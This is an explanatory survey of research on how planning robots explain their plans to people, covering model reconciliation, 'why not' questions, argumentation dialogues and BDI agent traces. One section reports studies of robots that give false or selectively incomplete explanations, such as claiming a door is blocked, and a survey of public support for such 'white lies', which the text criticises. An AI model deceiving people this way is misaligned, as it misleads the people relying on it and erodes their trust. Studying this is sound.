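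A monotonic explanation would have avoided this. It works even if the person already knows other true facts or learns them later, so it doesn't fail when the robot underestimates what the person knows. It can still fail if the person has a false belief that the robot never suspected, such as that Fetch drops anything it is holding when it tucks its arm. Later methods work with a range of possible mental models, or have the robot ask the person what they believe.

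The method also assumes that the person can plan as well as the robot, which is doubtful for a task like the delivery round with twenty stops. In the timing tests, much of the computer's work went into checking whether a plan was optimal, and the listener would have to do the same in their head. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest two ways to relax this assumption. The robot could stop explaining once its plan's cost is within some margin δ of the best cost in the mental model, or compare its plan with only the few plans the person is most likely to think of.

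Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the unexpected pattern of requests in the second study partly to people's limited ability to plan. The rules of the game also gave players a reason to make unnecessary requests. A right answer earned 70 points more than a wrong one, and an explanation took 5 points off the score, so asking was worthwhile whenever an explanation would raise the chance of being right by more than about seven percentage points. Players also knew that their map might be out of date, so even someone who could see that a route was the best on their map had good reason to ask whether the map was right. The study can't distinguish players who doubted their planning from players who doubted their map.

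The formula assumes that the person accepts whatever they hear, because M_H + E contains every update. The second study's design made the same assumption, since the robot's corrections appeared directly on the player's map and were always true. A real commander might suspect that a sensor has misread smoke as rubble and reject the update, and any explanation that depends on it would then fail. The commander may also be right, but the search can change only M_H, so it can't correct M_R.

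### False and selective explanations

The search tries only updates that agree with M_R, but Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that a designer could remove this rule. The program could then produce explanations that the robot knows to be false, and would choose one whenever it was shorter than the true explanation. This would offer no advantage with Fetch, where the true explanation takes only one update, but it could when the true explanation takes many.

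*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a rescuer who takes a roundabout route through a damaged building because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. When a teammate asks why, an honest answer has to list every pile of rubble, since one alone would not explain the detour. The rescuer could instead say that a certain door is blocked, which would explain the whole detour but is false. This answer would satisfy the teammate, and it is shorter, which matters because communication is limited.

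They put this case and others to 147 people recruited online. Forty-nine imagined dealing with a human teammate, 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards a human, and 48 imagined dealing with a robot teammate. People tended to be either for or against the deceptions, with few in between. The white lie about the door got more support than steering a teammate away from an unsearched area by saying it was clear. The white lie was most popular when told to a robot, with about 60% in favour. Support for it fell when participants heard that the teammate would probably find out, unless that teammate was a robot.

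The group relevant to explanation dialogues judged cases in which a robot deceived a human. Its answers across all the cases were almost the same as those about deception between humans, so people did not seem to hold the robot to a different standard. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that the public is, at least in the abstract, positive towards lying for the greater good, which is a strong conclusion when the answers split into two camps. The wording also favoured lying, because it asked whether it was fine to give untrue information "since it achieves the purpose of the explanation more effectively". The question assumed the benefit, but a robot that misleads a rescuer cannot reliably predict how the rescuer will act on the false belief. For example, a rescuer who thinks the door is blocked won't use it as a way out.

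Many more participants supported a truthful summary of the situation. The rescuer could say that the left and right parts of the building are no longer connected on the upper side. This is accurate, although the rescuer did not reason in those terms when choosing the route. Only 15% of those who imagined a human teammate objected, and support was about ten percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation. A robot that can summarise has less reason to lie, because a summary can be as short as the white lie. The basic search cannot produce summaries because it works only with elementary statements.

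Chakraborti and Kambhampati consider a robot that shares its team's goal but deceives people to reach it. They distinguish this from the better-known problem of machines that pursue the wrong goal. They compare the robot to a doctor who withholds bad news or prescribes a placebo, and they report that support for such practices has fallen among both doctors and patients. They also cite the philosopher Sissela Bok, who warns of cumulative harm: a placebo works only as long as patients trust their doctors, and trust wears away once people know that doctors deceive. Similarly, people who learn that a robot sometimes invents blocked doors will stop believing it about real ones. Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because patients know that the relationship is unequal and expect it to end when they recover, while people who work with a robot have no such understanding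 with it.

A robot can also mislead without saying anything false. In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues gave an example set in the damaged building. The commander expects the robot to take a route that is now blocked. The robot takes another route, which is open but marked as blocked on the commander's map. The shortest explanation is that the robot's route is open. This satisfies the commander, who still believes that the expected route is open too. The omission matters if the commander then orders a second team to take the blocked route.

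In their 2024 book, Sreedharan and colleagues grant that one could call minimal explanations lies by omission, because such explanations may rely on the person's false beliefs to stay simple. They then restrict the word "lie" to communicating what the agent knows to be false, so the discussion that follows does not cover minimal explanations. Their 2021 article defends leaving things out on the grounds that people do it all the time. Schools, for example, teach Newton's physics before Einstein's.

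The Fetch table shows more exactly when an omission relies on a false belief. "Moving needs a tucked arm" satisfies the person only because they wrongly think the position of the torso doesn't matter. If they knew it did, the same sentence would leave them puzzled. A monotonic explanation also leaves things out, but it would still work if the person knew all the rest. This comes close to the ordinary idea that an honest account should still hold up when people discover what it left out. Monotonic explanations are longer, however, and in two of the three test domains they took much longer to find.

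Even a monotonic explanation covers only the plan in question. The person may use what they learned for something else, like the driver who hears about the torso but not the arm. They can't tell from the explanation what the robot left out, but they can find out more by naming an alternative and asking why the robot rejected it.

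## Answering "why not" questions about a plan

In model reconciliation, the robot has to work out what the person has misunderstood. Alternatively, the person can start by asking a question. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, built a system in which the person asks why the plan isn't different in some respect, and the planner makes a second plan with that difference. The person compares the two plans and can then ask another question. The planner doesn't need to estimate M_H, because the person's questions show where their expectations differ from the plan.

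### What people ask

To find out which questions such a system has to handle, Krarup and colleagues showed three animated plans to 15 people with no background in planning. In the first, a family crossed a river by boat. In another, trucks and aeroplanes delivered packages, and in another, a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, six were "what" and five were "how".

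| Question | Times asked | What the planner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan? | 75 | Leave A out |
| Why A at this point rather than B? | 35 | Do B at this point and replan from there |
| Why isn't A in the plan? | 17 | Include A |
| Why does A come before (or after) B? | 10 | Reverse the order |
| Why does A happen outside this period? | 6 | Allow A only within the period |
| Why does A happen at this time? | 6 | Do A earlier or later by at least a given amount |
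| Why doesn't A happen in this period? | 2 | Do A within the period, and at other times if useful |

The other 17 were the "what" and "how" questions, plus six unrelated to the plan, such as why a pink square in the animation had turned green.

About 90% of the questions were contrastive if "Why did it do A?" is read as "Why did it do A rather than not do it?", which is how the researchers classified the largest group. Only 35 questions named a different action that should have replaced A. For example, one participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman when the fisherman should have picked up the daughter.

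An unspoken alternative is easy to misunderstand, as with Miller's question about Elizabeth and the door. Krarup and colleagues avoid this by having the person choose a type of question from a menu and fill in the action and any times.

### From a question to a second plan

The program turns the question into a constraint φ, such as "the plan must not contain action a". It then builds a restricted model, M_R × φ. Any plan that works in this model also works in M_R and satisfies φ.

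The planning language has no direct way to forbid an action, so the program does it with ordinary facts and effects:

1. Add a new fact, "a not done", to the starting situation.
2. Make this fact false as an effect of a.
3. Add the fact to the goal.

To forbid an action *a*, the program adds to the goal a fact that *a* makes false and no action can make true again, so a plan that contains *a* cannot reach the goal. To require *a*, the program adds a fact "*a* done" to the goal and lets only *a* make it true. To confine an action to a certain period, it gives the action a precondition that holds only during that period. To put one action after another, it gives the later action a precondition that only the earlier one can satisfy.

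To answer "why A at this point rather than B?", the program keeps the plan up to that point, carries out B in the model, and plans afresh from the resulting situation. The early steps may then be wasteful, since the planner chose them as part of a plan that included A. Someone who doesn't care when B happens can get a better comparison by forbidding A with one question and requiring B with the next.

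Because the constraint is part of the model, the planner needs no changes. The program checks the second plan against M_R and shows it beside the first, with the cost of each. Colours mark the actions that are new, missing or at a different time. The person can then add another constraint, or return to an earlier model and try something else.

### Two robots in a warehouse

Krarup and colleagues illustrate the method with two robots, Tom and Jerry, in a warehouse whose six shelves form a ring. Only one robot fits at a shelf at a time. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must prepare a shelf before either robot can put a pallet on it, and a robot can't prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet. The best plan is the one that takes the least time.

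In the best plan, Tom prepares shelves 6 and 1 and then drives to shelf 2. Jerry takes pallet 1 to shelf 6, picks up pallet 2 there and takes it to shelf 1.

| Question | What happens in the second plan | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| (Original plan) | | 20.0 |
| Why does Tom drive on to shelf 2? | Tom goes back for pallet 2 and delivers it | 23.5 |
| Why does Jerry deliver pallet 1 before pallet 2? | Jerry delivers pallet 2, then Tom delivers pallet 1 | 27.5 |
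| Why doesn't Tom prepare shelf 1 at least eight minutes later? | Tom is in the way, and Jerry has to wait | 27.5 |
| Why does Tom prepare shelf 6 rather than pick up pallet 2 there? | No plan exists | – |

If Tom stays at shelf 1, Jerry can't get in to deliver pallet 2. Tom's drive to shelf 2 looks pointless because Tom has no work left to do, but it saves three and a half minutes compared with staying.

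The last question leads to a dead end. Once Tom has picked up pallet 2, both robots are carrying pallets, no shelf is ready, and neither robot can prepare one. The researchers give this reason in their paper, but their system can report only that it found no plan. They leave explaining such failures to later work.

A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a useless way. If the person asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the second plan, which takes 23 minutes, has Tom prepare it and then carry on much as before, but neither robot uses the shelf. Krarup and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter constraint requiring the action to contribute to a goal. The planner then produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts pallet 1 on shelf 4, immediately picks it up and drives on. Someone who asks about shelf 4 probably has a sensible use for it in mind, but the constraint doesn't specify that use.

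### How long the answers take

An extra constraint can make planning much harder, and a slow answer would hold up the conversation. The researchers measured the effect on planning time with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 problems from three standard planning domains. For each problem, the median increase was under four seconds. Individual questions varied far more. One added almost two minutes, while another saved four minutes because the constraint kept the planner out of a fruitless part of the search.

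These times exclude 86 questions for which the planner found no plan within the limit, which was three minutes for most problems. Thirty of the 86 were about leaving an action out, the type of question people asked most often in the first study. The planner failed on a quarter of all questions of this type, including all ten on two small problems. The researchers suggest that the plans may have had few actions to spare, but the planner didn't prove that any of these problems was impossible. The person asking therefore can't tell whether the action is essential or the planner ran out of time.

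A second test simulated long conversations. For each of 30 problems, the program asked up to 12 random questions in a row and kept all the earlier constraints in force. The planner had five minutes per question and got through all 12 on 20 of the problems. On three, it managed four or fewer. Planning time rose significantly over the conversation in only four cases, and the failures usually came from one awkward constraint rather than from a gradual build-up. (The test left out the "A rather than B" questions because they make the remaining problem smaller.)

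### Plans with continuous change

Many robots operate in *hybrid systems*, which combine separate actions with continuous change. For example, a driver presses the accelerator at one moment, and the speed then keeps rising. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends the method to such systems. Sarwar and colleagues first published this work in 2020 and added a web-based tool in 2024.

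One example is a car that must travel at least 30 units of distance and then stop. Each "accelerate" action raises its acceleration by 1, and each "decelerate" action lowers it by 1. Between actions, speed and distance change continuously. The engine explodes if the car is still accelerating when its speed reaches 100.

Sarwar covers eight types of question. Five are about replacing, forbidding, reordering, delaying or advancing actions. The other three are about why an action occurs so many times, why the plan takes so long, and why it has so many steps.

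In the car example, a plan with fewer actions can take longer. Suppose the car starts from rest and its acceleration must stay between −2 and 2. The fastest plan accelerates twice, later decelerates four times, and then stops. It has seven actions and takes about 7.7 units of time. If the person asks why the car accelerates twice rather than once, the fastest plan that accelerates only once has five actions but takes about 9.5 units. The tool finds a good alternative by repeatedly revising the model and replanning, using bisection to approach the best value.

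A failure to find a plan is especially hard to interpret in hybrid systems, because no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. Sarwar therefore adds a separate check that tries to prove that the goal cannot be reached within a set bound. If it succeeds, the person learns that no plan exists within that bound, rather than only that the planner found none.

### What users thought of the comparisons

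Krarup and colleagues tested their system with 20 volunteers, mostly students, engineers, software developers and researchers. The volunteers imagined they worked in Tom and Jerry's warehouse and questioned the plan until they were satisfied. All of them saw each new plan beside the original, but only half saw the coloured differences and highlighted costs.

| Group | Questions per person | Minutes spent | Median satisfaction, out of 5 |
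|---|---|---|---|
| With highlighting | 5.1 | 24.2 | 4 |
| Without highlighting | 3.7 | 21.1 | 3 |

This suggests that people like to have the differences pointed out. The study can't show whether asking questions helped, because both groups could ask them. It also measured how satisfied people felt and didn't test whether they understood the plan. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for the given test statistic and a comparison of 20 people. The test probably counted each answer on the questionnaire separately, which overstates the certainty.

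Participants also wanted reasons. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", and others asked for the logic behind an action or for an explanation in a sentence. A person who sees two plans side by side can tell that an alternative takes longer, but has to work out why.

### Arguing that a plan works

*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) presents a dialogue in which the planner gives reasons in words. The dialogue uses *argument schemes*, which are templates with premises and a conclusion. The user can challenge the premises with four standard *critical questions*, and the planner has one type of argument to answer each.

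| The user's question | The planner's argument | What the user can question next |
|---|---|---|
| Can this plan be a solution? | Its actions lead from the starting situation to one where all the goals hold | Any action, situation or goal |
| Can the robot carry out this action? | The action's preconditions hold in the current situation | The situation |
| Can this situation come about? | A certain action produces it from the situation before | The action |
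| Can the robot achieve this goal? | A certain action leads to a situation where the goal holds | The action or the situation |

In the Fetch example, the user would first ask whether the four-step plan can be a solution. The planner would go through the steps and show that the block ends up at location 2. If the user asked whether the robot can carry out the move, the planner would answer yes, because the arm is tucked and the torso lowered. If the user then asked how the arm and torso got into that position, the planner would point to the tuck action. The user might then be satisfied and stop.

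A shared record, the *commitment store*, holds every question and argument so far. The user can go back and challenge any earlier argument, but can't ask the same question about the same part of the plan twice. A plan has a limited number of parts, so the dialogue must come to an end. It does so in one of three ways:

- The planner can't build an argument because a premise is false. The plan is invalid and the explanation unacceptable.
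- The user has asked every possible question and the planner has answered them all. The plan is valid and the explanation acceptable.
- The user has no wish to ask more. The explanation counts as acceptable, although the dialogue hasn't established that the plan is valid.

These rules rest on a formal theory of argument in which each question attacks an argument and each answer attacks the question. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments already found to stand defeat all its attackers. The second test is repeated until it adds no more arguments. In the Fetch dialogue, nothing attacks the argument about tucking, so it stands. It defeats the question about the situation, which restores the argument about moving, and that in turn restores the argument for the whole plan. Mahesar and Parsons prove that the argument for the whole plan stands if and only if the plan is valid.

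However, a valid plan can be a poor one. If Fetch carried the block three times round the room before putting it down, the planner could still answer every question, because none of the four questions lets the user ask why the robot didn't do something else. The proof also assumes that the user accepts as true only what is in the planner's model, so the commander of the rescue robot could not tell it about a passage that had just reopened. An explanation also counts as "acceptable" if the user ends the dialogue by giving up in confusion.

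Even so, these arguments could supply some of the reasons that the warehouse volunteers missed. They don't depend on how the planner found its plan, so a system could use them to explain both plans in a comparison.

### Missing facts or different wishes

Krarup and colleagues object that model reconciliation assumes the planner knows M_H and deals only with optimal plans, although no algorithm can always find the optimal plan for problems with durations and quantities. They also object that more facts about the robot won't settle a disagreement over preferences, such as when a person has constraints in mind that nobody has told the planner about. They cite their co-author David Smith, who argued in 2012 in work on mission planning that questions about plans often arise because people and planners have different preferences.

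Model reconciliation works better than answering "why not" questions when the person lacks a fact. If someone asks why the Fetch robot tucks its arm, the planner tries to plan without the tuck and fails. The person learns that the tuck is necessary but not what it is for. Model reconciliation tells them that "moving requires a tucked arm", a rule they can use the next time they steer the robot, and they don't have to think of the right question to learn it.

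The experiments don't settle the matter, because each group studied a situation that fits its own theory. Krarup and colleagues described the planning problems to their 15 participants in detail before collecting questions, so few false beliefs can have remained. Chakraborti and colleagues gave the players in their rescue game an out-of-date map, so missing facts were the main thing to explain. Neither group measured how often people are surprised for each reason in practice.

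One case from industry suggests that users' questions change with experience. When engineers introduced automated planning for drilling, users at first asked mostly about the model, to check that it was correct. Once they understood and trusted it, they were more likely to ask about particular actions and the alternatives to them. Model reconciliation therefore seems better suited to new users, while answering questions about alternatives seems better suited to users who know the system well.

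Questions about alternatives also help on the delivery round with twenty stops, where the person has no false belief to correct. The person can ask why the robot doesn't visit the bakery before the school, and see how much longer that route would take. Krarup and colleagues consider the two methods complementary.

### When the person's alternative is better

If the planner's first plan is optimal, no question can lead to a cheaper one. The restricted model only removes plans, so

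C*(M_R × φ) ≥ C*(M_R).

If the second plan turns out better, the first wasn't optimal. This happened often on the harder problems in the timing tests, even though the questions were random. In one delivery problem, replacing a single action shortened the plan from 256 to 171 units of time. A person who knows the work and suspects a particular weakness may well ask more useful questions than random ones.

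If the planner can miss a good plan the first time, it can also miss a good version of the person's idea. So a higher cost for the second plan shows only that the planner found no better version in the time it had.

A person may also want an alternative that the robot rates as worse. Suppose a robot asked to darken a room plans to break the light bulbs. When the person asks why, the planner excludes that action and produces a second plan, which is to switch off the lights. This plan scores worse in M_R, but the person gladly accepts it. However, the constraint applies only to this plan and leaves M_R unchanged, so the robot may plan to break the bulbs in the next room.

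Like model reconciliation, the method can't help when M_R is wrong. If the rescue robot has mistaken smoke for rubble, the commander can ask for a route through the corridor, but the method won't find one, because every plan in the restricted model must also work in M_R, where the corridor is blocked. Someone has to correct M_R, or the commander has to overrule the robot.

The person may settle on the original plan, the latest one or one from the middle of the conversation, or may reject them all. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't tell which of these has happened, because it never asks what the person thinks. Before acting on such a conversation, a robot has to ask which plan the person has chosen.

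## Dialogue when the robot does not know what the person believes

Model reconciliation requires the robot to know M_H, while comparing plans on request may not show the person why their alternative is worse. Several researchers have tried to avoid both problems by having the robot and the person take turns. Each question or objection from the person reveals a little of M_H, and the robot responds to what it has learned.

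### Four moves and a public record

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023; presented at the knowledge representation conference KR 2024) sets out rules for such a dialogue. The explainer has a finite set of logical statements, M_R. The explainee also has a finite set, M_H, which contains what the explainee thinks the explainer's statements are and may be empty. Neither party can see the other's set. The dialogue is about a decision that follows from M_R but not from M_H, such as "the long way round is the best route".

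An *argument* consists of a claim and the premises that imply it. The premises must be consistent with each other, and all of them must be necessary. One argument is a *counterargument* to another if their premises cannot all be true together. The parties take turns, making one of four moves each time.

| Move | Who can make it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Explainee | To open the dialogue, or later about a premise the explainer has used, if it doesn't follow from M_H and the explainee hasn't queried it before |
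| Support | Explainer | Right after a query, if the explainer has a new argument for the queried statement |
| Refute | Either | Against a premise or claim in any of the other party's arguments, if there is a new counterargument |
| Understand | Either | When the party has no other move |

As in Mahesar and Parsons's dialogue, a public commitment store records everything the parties say, and each can use the other's recorded statements in refutations. The explainee prefers refuting to querying, and the explainer prefers supporting to refuting. Both prefer the argument with the fewest premises.

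The dialogue ends when the explainee makes the "understand" move. Vasileiou and colleagues chose this word over "agree" because the explainee only has to grasp the explainer's reasons and may still reject them.

### A dialogue in nine moves

Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate the rules with an example that uses letters for statements. The example's logic fits the damaged building if the letters have the following meanings.

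| In M_R | In M_H |
|---|---|
| There is smoke in the building | The corridor is open |
| The long way round is free of smoke | If the corridor is open, the long way is not the best route |
| If both of these are true, the long way is the best route | The scanner can't tell smoke from rubble |
| The corridor is blocked | If the scanner can't tell them apart and there is smoke, it hasn't found rubble |
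| If the corridor is blocked, it isn't open | |
| The scanner has found rubble in the corridor | |
| If the scanner has found rubble there, the corridor is blocked | |

The commander first queries why the long way is the best route (move 1). The robot supports its choice by saying that there is smoke in the building and the long way is free of it (move 2). The commander refutes the conclusion by saying that the corridor is open (move 3), and the robot refutes that by saying that the corridor is blocked (move 4). The commander queries why the robot believes this (move 5), and the robot answers that its scanner has found rubble there (move 6).

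At move 7, the commander objects that the scanner can't tell smoke from rubble. The robot said at move 2 that there is smoke, so the commander concludes that it hasn't found rubble. The robot makes the "understand" move (move 8), and the commander does the same (move 9).

The robot has no independent evidence against the last objection. Read strictly, the rules would still let it argue that, since it has found rubble and there is smoke, the scanner must be able to tell the two apart. That reply would assume the point in dispute, and the published example doesn't use it.

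The same example shows how the framework differs from two older types of dialogue. In a persuasion dialogue, the explainer tries to change the explainee's mind about the route and fails after eight moves. In an information-seeking dialogue, the explainee asks for the reasons and accepts them one by one, but never gets a chance to mention the corridor.

### Measuring what the explainee has learned

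To estimate how well the explainee understands the explainer, Vasileiou and colleagues measure how similar M_H has become to M_R. Let |M| be the number of statements in a model, and let B_H and B_R be the sets of simple facts that follow from M_H and M_R, such as "the corridor is not open". The similarity is the average of two fractions:

2 · |M_H ∩ M_R| / (|M_H| + |M_R|) and 2 · |B_H ∩ B_R| / (|B_H| + |B_R|).

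Here ∩ marks what two sets have in common, so identical models score 1. The models in the example have nothing in common at first and score 0.

After the dialogue, the explainee adds the robot's premises to M_H, starting with those in the robot's latest argument, and removes earlier statements that conflict with them. The explainee stops when both queried statements follow from M_H. By then, M_H contains all seven of the robot's statements and two of the explainee's own. The fractions are 14/16 and 12/13, so the similarity is 0.90.

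A one-shot explanation, which gives only the updates needed for the original question, adds the three statements about smoke and the long way and removes "the corridor is open". Vasileiou and colleagues give the resulting similarity as 0.50, but their formula gives about 0.56. Their calculation seems to leave out "the corridor is not open", which also follows from the updated model.

The dialogue would do better by either figure, but this measure gives a higher score to whichever method passes on more of M_R, and a one-shot explanation is short by design. A robot that recited its whole model would score close to 1 without letting the person ask anything. Still, the one-shot explanation leaves a real gap here, because the commander would accept the route while believing that the scanner had found nothing in the corridor, the opposite of what the robot's model contains.

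### Why every dialogue ends, and ends in success

Vasileiou and colleagues prove two theorems, the first of which is that every dialogue terminates. Both models are finite and the parties can't repeat a move, so they eventually run out of moves, as in Mahesar and Parsons's dialogue. A party with no other move left can always make the "understand" move, so the dialogue can't get stuck.

The proof is sound for two programs that follow the rules. The ban on repetition is awkward for people, though, because someone who didn't understand an answer can't ask the same question again. The theorem also sets no useful limit on length, since a finite dialogue can still take hundreds of moves.

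The second theorem is that every terminated dialogue is successful. A dialogue is successful if all the queried statements follow from M_H once the explainee has updated it with some of the robot's arguments. The theorem holds because the update, by definition, always keeps the robot's premises and removes whatever conflicts with them from the explainee's original statements. The robot's premises imply its conclusions, so the explainee ends up with those conclusions too.

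The explainee's objections therefore do not affect success. In the example, the dialogue counts as successful even though the robot never answers the point about smoke. The update deletes the rule about the scanner from M_H. The robot's first answer already implied that the long way is best, so moves 3 to 9 make no difference to success on the original question.

Vasileiou and colleagues reply that M_H contains only what the explainee thinks the robot knows. The explainee can therefore adopt the robot's statements into M_H without conceding that they are true. If the scanner has mistaken smoke for rubble, the commander now knows where the robot went wrong and can overrule it.

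This answers the charge that the theorem makes the robot right by definition. It also means that the framework represents the commander's beliefs about the robot but not their beliefs about the building. An objection that the robot is mistaken stays in the public record, but no rule leads the robot to check its scanner. A designer could at least have the system list the unanswered refutations at the end, so that they are visible even when the dialogue counts as successful.

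### Simulated dialogues and a disconnected robot

Vasileiou and colleagues tested the framework on randomly generated models with between 200 and 800,000 statements. They combined 16 sizes with four levels of conflict between M_R and M_H and ran each of the 64 combinations five times. A program played both parties, and each dialogue began with a single query.

The average dialogue length ranged from 5 to 556 moves and exceeded 150 in 17 of the 64 combinations. The longest dialogues took the computer about 14 minutes, but this includes only the time needed to construct arguments, because the researchers assumed that communication takes no time. If each move took ten seconds to say and understand, 556 moves would take over an hour and a half.

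The dialogue usually increased similarity more than a one-shot explanation did. In the most favourable case, the dialogue raised it by 68 percentage points and the one-shot explanation by 38. The one-shot explanation did better in two combinations, although Vasileiou and colleagues report that the dialogue "consistently" did better. The simulated explainee adopted every update, so the gains measure how much the robot passed on but can't show how much a person would retain.

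The test with people used a fictional household robot called Roomie that appears to be disconnected from the internet. Participants read an introduction saying that the app described Roomie as connected, that the cable was secure, and that a flashing light suggested the internet port was in use. They then asked Roomie why it was disconnected. Of the 97 people who finished, 49 received a one-shot explanation, computed by assuming that M_H consisted of the information in the introduction. The other 48 could choose follow-up questions from a menu and stop when they liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about what was wrong with Roomie and could earn a two-dollar bonus for correct answers.

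| Group | People | Correct answers, out of 4 | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| – one follow-up question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| – more than one | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The differences between the one-shot and dialogue groups are statistically significant. However, each test question had four possible answers, so someone who guessed every time would average 1.0. The one-shot group scored far below that, which suggests that something had led them to the wrong answers. The introduction may be to blame, because some wrong answers repeated parts of it, such as that the internet port was in use. (The light was flashing because the battery was low.)

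The study shows that people who could get more information from Roomie knew more about its faults. No group received the same facts in a single message, so the study doesn't show that the dialogue itself helped them learn. The comparison between people who asked one question and people who asked several is even weaker evidence, because they chose how many questions to ask, and those who cared more about the answer probably also read more carefully.

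### Exchanging proposals and responses

*On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) describes an earlier protocol in which the person never has to ask anything. It is written in answer set programming, where a programmer states a problem as logical rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. Here, each set corresponds to a plan.

In each round, the robot sends a *proposal*, which consists of its optimal plan and a set of model updates. The person sends back one of four *responses*:

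- With these updates, your plan is one of the best available. This ends the dialogue.
- Some of the updates are unnecessary, because my model already agrees with yours there.
- Your plan still doesn't work in my model, because this action fails for lack of this fact.
- I still have a shorter plan, and here it is.

The robot first presents its plan without any updates, then uses the person's responses to work out what M_H must contain. Suppose the person replies that an action in the plan fails because some fact doesn't hold. If the action also requires that fact in M_R, the person must have missed something that makes it true, either an effect of an earlier action or a fact about the starting situation. If the action doesn't require it in M_R, the person wrongly believes that it does. When the person offers a shorter plan, the robot tries it in M_R, finds where it fails, and looks for updates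 that would make the person see the failure too. It puts the possible combinations of updates in a queue and sends the smallest first.

Dung and Son give an example with two blocks. Block A is on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot's plan has four steps: take A off B, put A down, pick up B, and stack it on A. The person thinks the robot only needs to stack B on A. The robot explains that it must be holding B first. The person suggests picking up B and stacking it, and the robot explains that it can't pick up a block with another on top of it. The person then agrees with the robot's plan.

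A third difference remains because the person still doesn't know that the robot can take one block off another only if the first is on the second. The robot can't detect this because the false belief doesn't lead to a shorter plan. With a different arrangement of blocks it does, and the robot then discovers and corrects it. The dialogue therefore reveals only the parts of M_H that affect the plan under discussion.

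The protocol also requires the person to judge each proposal against their original model, as if they had never heard the rejected ones. With Fetch, for example, the robot might first explain that moving needs a lowered torso, and the person would reply that the robot's plan now looks impossible. The robot would then try the other single update, that moving needs a tucked arm. This would succeed if the person disregarded the first explanation, but a real person would remember both and, not knowing that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, would still think the plan impossible.

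Dung and Son tested the protocol on 12 planning problems with six kinds of error in M_H, such as missing preconditions and missing actions. A program played the person. The dialogues took between one and seven rounds, and the explanations matched those of earlier systems that knew M_H in advance. A short dialogue could still produce a long explanation. In one case with missing actions, the dialogue took three rounds and the final explanation contained 41 updates. The slowest dialogue took 69 minutes, nearly all of it spent on planning, because both sides have to search for optimal plans repeatedly.

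The work was tested, though not with people, so Vasileiou and colleagues are unfair to describe it as purely theoretical and without experiments. The dialogue would also demand a lot of the person, who would have to find the best plan in their own model every round.

A related method deals with goals that the robot can't reach. In Sarwar's version for hybrid systems, the person proposes a plan, and the robot names the first part that can't work, such as a connection that doesn't exist or a step that breaks a physical limit. The person corrects M_H and proposes another plan. They repeat this until M_H contains no plan either, and by then the person can see why the robot has none.

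### Finding where two accounts diverge

Many robots don't compute a complete plan in advance. A *belief-desire-intention agent*, or BDI agent, has a library of rules for what to do when it holds certain beliefs. (BDI researchers call these rules "plans".) *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) uses a simple BDI agent that repeats three steps: it perceives its surroundings, selects the highest-priority rule whose conditions match its beliefs, and carries out that rule.

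A *trace* records what the agent perceived, believed, selected and did at each moment. In the dialogue, each party has a trace of what it thinks happened and reveals it piece by piece. One party begins by asking why the agent did or didn't do something at a certain time. The answer to a question about an action is the rule that triggered it. For a rule, the answer is the beliefs that satisfied its conditions, and for a belief, it is the perception or earlier rule that produced it.

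Dennis and Oren give the example of a rover that has to drive to a waypoint and then to a drilling site. It may drive only if it believes that the terrain is safe. The person asks why it didn't leave the waypoint at time 17, and the rover asks why they think it should have. The person names the rule for driving on. When the rover asks about that rule, the person gives the three beliefs behind it: that the rover was at the waypoint, that it had the goal of driving on, and that the terrain was safe. The rover agrees with the first two but not the third. When the person asks why, it says that it perceived unsafe terrain at time 15.

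Because the rover did not know what the person believed, it had to check each belief in turn. The dialogue took 12 utterances, and only the last few concerned the disagreement. If the rover had known the person's beliefs, a single sentence about the terrain would have been enough.

In another example, a robot inspects a site such as a nuclear waste store. The walls and the barrels are both due for inspection, and the robot inspects the barrels, but the person expected it to inspect the walls. After five utterances, the dialogue shows that the robot and the person give priority to different rules. It ends there, without settling which priority is correct. Dennis and Oren intend their method partly for debugging, where the priority in the robot's library may well be the mistake.

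Dennis and Oren prove that these dialogues always end. Each chain of questions goes back in time until it reaches a perception, a rule that one party doesn't know, a difference in priority or a point of agreement. They also prove that if the parties disagree about an action, some dialogue will reveal the cause. To reach it, a party should never accept a statement it disagrees with and should always ask why. One dialogue may reveal only one cause, so the parties have to correct their traces and start again to find others. Dennis and Oren leave open how the parties should make those corrections.

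In their implementation, one of the two programs is labelled "human". Dennis and Oren (2022) later published a longer account, which Vasileiou and colleagues criticise for lacking an experimental evaluation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested explanations with people, but used single explanations rather than dialogues. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred answers to "why this rather than that?" and trusted the system more after them. However, he found no clear benefit from giving an explanation over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. A dialogue that uncovers the correct cause may therefore not help the person.

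### Shared words and honest answers

None of these protocols starts with a known M_H, but each replaces that assumption with others.

| | Vasileiou and colleagues | Dung and Son | Dennis and Oren |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person contributes | Queries and counterarguments | Their best plan, or the reason the robot's plan fails | Their account of what the agent believed and did, with times |
| Shared vocabulary | One logical language | The same terms for facts and actions | The same terms, rule format and timeline |
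| Honesty | Parties argue from their own model and the public record | Stated as an assumption | Parties can assert only what is in their own trace |
| The dialogue ends when | The explainee has nothing left to ask or refute | The robot's plan is optimal in the corrected M_H | The parties find a difference or agree |
| Tests with people | 97 people, with a menu of questions | None | None |

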